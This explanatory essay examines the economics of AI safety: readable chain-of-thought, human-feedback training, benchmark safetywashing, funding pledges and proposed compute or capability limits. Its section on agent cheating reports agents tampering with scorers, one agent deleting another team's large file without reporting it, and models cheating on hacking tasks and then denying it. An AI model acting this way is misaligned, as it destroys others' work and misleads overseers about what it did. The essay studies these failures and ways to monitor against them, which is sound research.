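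Critics worried mostly about what would come next. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). But OpenAI could now add many more loops. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that developers would scale up the hidden part until models reasoned almost entirely without words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

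Pachocki replied that monitoring may get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's November study partly supports this, since better text prediction by itself makes monitoring harder. But it also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so the critics were right that design matters.

### How large a gain would be enough

No company has published the efficiency gain at which it would give up readable reasoning, but a rough calculation can estimate the cost of keeping it. Suppose that written reasoning accounts for 80 percent of what a company spends on running a model. If reasoning in internal states took a third as many steps, as it did for Coconut on school mathematics, the total cost would fall by 53 percent. A company that kept the reasoning readable would then spend 2.1 times as much on running its model, and this ratio is its safety penalty. If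 internal states needed only a tenth as many steps, the penalty would be 3.6.

At the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices that Roodman and Bye measured, cost penalties of 2.1 and 3.6 times correspond to delays of about four and six months. A buyer might accept one such delay, but the readable model would remain two to four times as expensive as its rival every year. Chemical companies gave up on CFC substitutes when they expected a similar cost disadvantage. So a threefold reduction in steps might be enough for companies to switch, if the answers were equally good. No published result for models above a few billion parameters comes close to meeting that condition.

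Companies' choices suggest some willingness to accept small losses in performance or efficiency to keep reasoning readable. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in 2025, the model's written reasoning began to mix languages. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language and accepted slightly lower performance. It had a commercial reason to do so, because its users could read the reasoning. OpenAI says it limited Astra's looping to keep the reasoning legible, which suggests that it gave up some efficiency, though the amount is not public.

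Readable reasoning also benefits from being already established. Reinforcement learning, training data and monitoring software all work with text, and a developer who switched would have to replace much of this. An early lead and accumulated tools usually put safer methods at a disadvantage, but they help readable reasoning.

### What could keep reasoning readable

A shared rule would remove the fear of losing to a less careful competitor. Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. According to the report for Yicai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar techniques. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested that laws may be necessary.

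The simplest rule would limit how many calculations a model may perform in sequence between one word and the next. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 shows that companies can already measure this number, and an inspector with access to a model's design could check it. The limit would stop developers from adding ever more loops, but it wouldn't stop ordinary models from learning to do more with the layers they have.

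Regulators could instead require a minimum score on tests of how well people or software can follow a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of whether the text is legible and how much of the reasoning it covers. These would detect a decline from any cause, but a legible explanation can still leave out something important. Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to create such tests, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train or release. OpenAI has followed part of this advice by including a chapter on monitorability, with an evaluation by AISI, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but publishing a score does not oblige a company to act if the score falls.

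Customer demand alone is unlikely to protect readable reasoning. Kahn notes that many businesses are complaining about the cost of leading models, which pushes developers away from readable reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of the reasoning since its first reasoning model, so most users could not tell whether the original had become less readable. If users could see all of it, companies might train the reasoning to look respectable, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Demand should be stronger among buyers who must account for what their AI did, such as lenders that have to explain a rejection. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) makes accountability its main argument against unreadable AI.

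AI companies may be the more reliable customers for readable reasoning. They use it to find faulty tests and investigate incidents, and they would lose that benefit if they switched to models without it. As with other safety measures, though, they have less reason to pay for the protection it gives everyone else.

Better tools could also reduce the penalty for keeping reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for making the model's output easier to predict. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. These models were built for research, so the method still has to be shown to work in a leading model, where its effect on performance would determine the penalty.

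This repair trains the reasoning directly, which a strict reading of Google's lesson would forbid. But Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning a particular behavior, while Bakker and Anwar reward informative reasoning whatever it contains. A ban on all training on written reasoning would rule out both. Korbak and colleagues had the same worry about firm commitments in 2025, since some training of this kind might make models safer.

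If models do move to reasoning in internal states, people might still translate those states into words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to do this. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports that researchers can already interpret and steer internal states in models of up to 8 billion parameters. A translation is harder to trust than reasoning originally written in words, though, because someone has to check that the translation is accurate.

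All these measures depend on knowing how quickly models are losing the need to write out their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading company to publish how long a task its models can complete without written reasoning, and how well they predict text. OpenAI has already done so. With the same figures from its competitors, a regulator could estimate when models will be able to do a given dangerous task without written reasoning.

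## What companies and governments have adopted and paid for

Companies adopted written reasoning because it improved their models' answers, and they adopted training on human feedback for much the same reason. Safety researchers developed this kind of training and nearly every AI company now uses it, so it is the best case for studying why developers adopt a safety technique. However, it supplements the dominant method rather than replacing it.

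### Training on human feedback

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the modern form of learning from human feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They wanted AI to pursue goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict what people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. This worked on simulated robots and video games even when people judged less than 1 percent of the system's behavior. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, so charity paid for some of the early work.

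Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. Contractors wrote sample answers to users' requests and ranked the model's own answers. In tests, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and needs over 100 times as much calculation per word. Training the full-sized model this way took less than 2 percent of the compute used for its original training. At the chip prices used earlier, that compute would cost about $8,000, plus the contractors' pay. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, but mixing in ordinary text prediction recovered most of the loss.

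By this measure the safety penalty was far below 1, although the small model still contained much less knowledge than the large one. People preferred the small model because it followed their instructions, whereas GPT-3 tended to continue a request as if it were the start of a web page. OpenAI soon made the new models its default, then used a similar method for ChatGPT. Its competitors followed, without needing government subsidies or requirements.

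Some safety researchers regret the success of human-feedback training. ChatGPT drew enormous investment into AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the method was partly to blame. Christiano replied in 2023 that it had little effect on the pace of AI, because companies would soon have made usable chatbots by other means, and that researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study harder problems. Ouyang's results partly support Christiano, since models trained only on the contractors' sample answers also beat the original GPT-3. A product like ChatGPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, but the work gave companies practice at reinforcement learning on language models, which they later used to train reasoning models.

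It is also unclear how much the method improved safety. It makes models more polite and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it rewards whatever people approve of, including errors they fail to notice. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people with limited time accepted a model's wrong answers more often after the model was trained this way, because it had become more persuasive but not more accurate.

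### Safety scores that rise with capability

If customers already want a safety property, or models gain it simply by getting bigger, safety funding may pay for progress that would have happened anyway. Richard Ren and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each of many safety benchmarks followed that score.

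About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A company could raise such a score by spending more on compute and then describe the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Scores on other benchmarks had little connection with capability or got worse as it rose. For example, more capable models had more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The results also depended on the formula used. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy rose almost perfectly with capability, while another hardly changed.

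A property with a high correlation needs no special support, though it can still be important. A model that gets more facts right, for example, is safer for a doctor to use. Ren and colleagues followed up in 2025 with a test called MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. Since compute alone had not made models more honest, research on honesty could make a difference.

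### Why some AI agents cheat more than others

This test could also apply to cheating by AI agents. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a benchmark that gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which the agent cheats, such as by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

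| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Compute alone is a poor explanation for the nearly 80-fold spread in cheating rates. All four developers can afford enormous training runs, and xAI has some of the largest data centers in the world. Gray Swan's reports on GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are dated five days apart, yet one model cheated 17 times as often as the other. Capability may matter, because the newer models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than their older ones. Repeating the *Safetywashing* calculation on all 20 models would show how much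 of the spread remains among models of equal capability.

Developers' training practices are a more likely cause. If the check that decides a model's reward has a loophole, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior exploits it. A company can look for such loopholes and fix them before training. Anthropic trains models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix these faults, since customers will complain if their files disappear. Nielsen's safety loop should therefore work fairly well for everyday cheating.

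The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. The rates also depend on the task and the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises. Without a warning, they cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more after a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cyber tasks that July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier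 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Developers can greatly reduce bad behavior without giving up the dominant method. This favors safeguards over substitutes, because a company whose agents cheat in 1 percent of runs has less reason to pay for a new design. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence about rare and serious misbehavior, especially from models that can tell when someone is testing them.

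### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

Preventing rare disasters brings a company less revenue than preventing everyday cheating, so work on rare disasters depends more on what the company's leaders choose to set aside for it. In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, pledging 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team. The team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was to learn within four years how to control AI much smarter than people.

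Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Based on interviews with people familiar with the team, *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts" across the company.

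This promise differed from the original, which concerned one research problem. Safety efforts across a company could include filtering requests for help with weapons or training a chatbot to refuse them. Altman gave no figures that would let an outsider check either version. *Fortune*'s account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what Leike said publicly.

Even if OpenAI had kept its 2023 pledge, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only compute already secured. If the company's compute tripled every year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds its compute spending is growing, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and 0.7 percent after three. To keep pace, a pledge has to be a share of current compute, with a definition of what counts and an auditor who can see the records.

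### What governments and charities pay for

Public and charitable programs do not depend on an AI company's goodwill, but they are small. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and others later added money, and by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and made its first 60 grants. Most of the funded work is on the theory of controlling advanced AI, or on ways to test and correct the kind of AI that companies already make.

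Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI. Its original aim was to combine AI with mathematical models of the world, so that a system running a power grid, for instance, would come with a proof that its actions stay within agreed limits. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to fund specialized AI that would use these mathematical tools. Commercial models were improving so fast that ARIA thought its money would do more if spent on the tools themselves. The same thing happened in formal verification, where general models ended up writing the proofs. Anyone funding a separate kind of AI faces this risk, since the dominant method can overtake a project before the project has trained any models.

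Bengio's LawZero is the closest of these to a program for a substitute. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists.

The three programs total roughly $145 million, committed over several years. In February 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers, or about $145 million every two hours.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because data centers also run email, online shops and video, and testing whether a safer method works doesn't require $650 billion. Any of the three programs could have paid for the trial outlined earlier at a penalty of 10 (about $17 million), but at a penalty of 100 the trial would cost about as much as all three have together. Current funding is enough to discover a promising method, but far too small to subsidize its use against the dominant one, the way governments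 subsidized solar power.

### Reserving compute for safety

Chips are a large part of the cost of AI research, so some researchers want companies or governments to set compute aside for safety work. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a company that devoted a fifth of its compute to safety work would fall only about two months behind an otherwise equal rival, and one that devoted a third would fall between three and four months behind. The delay would be shorter if some of the safety work also improved the company's products, as human-feedback training did.

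Reserved compute can change the direction of research, but only if the rules specify its purpose. A company free to choose will tend to use it for safeguards that its customers notice. If outside researchers could use a fixed share to train large models with safety-favoring methods, they could run the experiments that companies have the least reason to run. The reserve would have little effect on the overall speed of AI progress.

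### Choosing which abilities come first

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from Forethought, suggests that an international AI project restrict only those large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce technologies such as engineered pathogens. Most proposals for such a project would put all training above a certain amount of compute under its control. Forethought worries most about the ability to automate AI research, because AI that improves AI could leave people very little time to respond to anything else.

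Other large runs could continue. Governments would pay for abilities that help people cope, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could use grants, prizes or advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet. Donors used such a commitment from 2009 to bring a pneumonia vaccine to poor countries. Forethought expects companies to accept this approach more readily than a blanket ban, because they could still profit from advanced AI. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they shared the benefits.

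The proposal would change the direction of AI progress by affecting the order in which abilities arrive, but it would not change how developers build AI. A superhuman forecaster could be as hard to understand as any other large network, and people would still have to decide whether to trust its advice. But a government could use the same tools to support a method that favors safety. For example, it could promise to buy a medical model that performs as well as the best opaque one and lets auditors find a planted flaw within a fixed time. The developer would have a guaranteed first customer, as solar cell makers had in the satellite industry, and the government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded.

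The abilities may be impossible to separate, because language models learn to write code, analyze policy and do research in the same training. Forethought also grants that a third party might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. It compares the legal difficulty to that of fraud, which governments punish even though they can't list every form in advance. It also argues that oversight would be manageable because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs.

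That last advantage would soon disappear under a fixed threshold. If Ho's best guess is right, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, so after three years a developer could reach the same capability with a thousandth of the compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more companies. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) identified a related weakness. Laws that target large training runs are based on the assumption that AI advances through larger pre-training, but companies were already turning to longer reasoning instead.

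### Limits on capability

A limit could apply to a model's measured ability instead of its compute. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at values of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, this means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about one half on a typical (geometric) average. He also expects the current ways of checking models to work less well by then. Companies would therefore agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can monitor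 AI in some specified better way. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

Comparing companies' scores takes care because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −700. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that because of this difference, a naive rule would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI researchers quickly replied that adjusting was easy.

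A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Perplexity therefore misses nearly all the gains from that period. Since GPT-5.3, pre-training has improved quickly again, so the measure is more useful now than it would have been in 2024.

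On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's equivalent figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and raised three objections. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the 2020 scaling rule is named after him. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his main example. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on a capability index, against 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse with almost no loss of ability. The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior.

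The last objection is a case of induced innovation, in which the route researchers turn to may be the more dangerous one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, which might then improve very suddenly once the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers to cap compute because a cap also slows the experiments that lead to better methods.

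A compute cap mostly changes the speed of progress, and it would leave a safer method that needs 10 times as much compute for the same capability permanently behind. A cap on capability would help that method more. If the dominant method had to stop at a certain level while compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the safer one would reach the same level after 20 months, though it would still cost more to run.

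Whether companies then chose a safety-favoring method would depend on what lifts the limit. Under Pachocki's proposal, all companies would wait for better monitoring, which gives them a reason to research monitoring but no reason to prefer a particular design. Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A rule based on the ability to evade monitoring could let a company go further with a model that people can monitor. Developers who used a safety-favoring method could then gain permission to build a more capable system, even if customers did not pay for the method. OpenAI staff have said they are not yet proposing a specific rule, so the companies could still write this condition into one.
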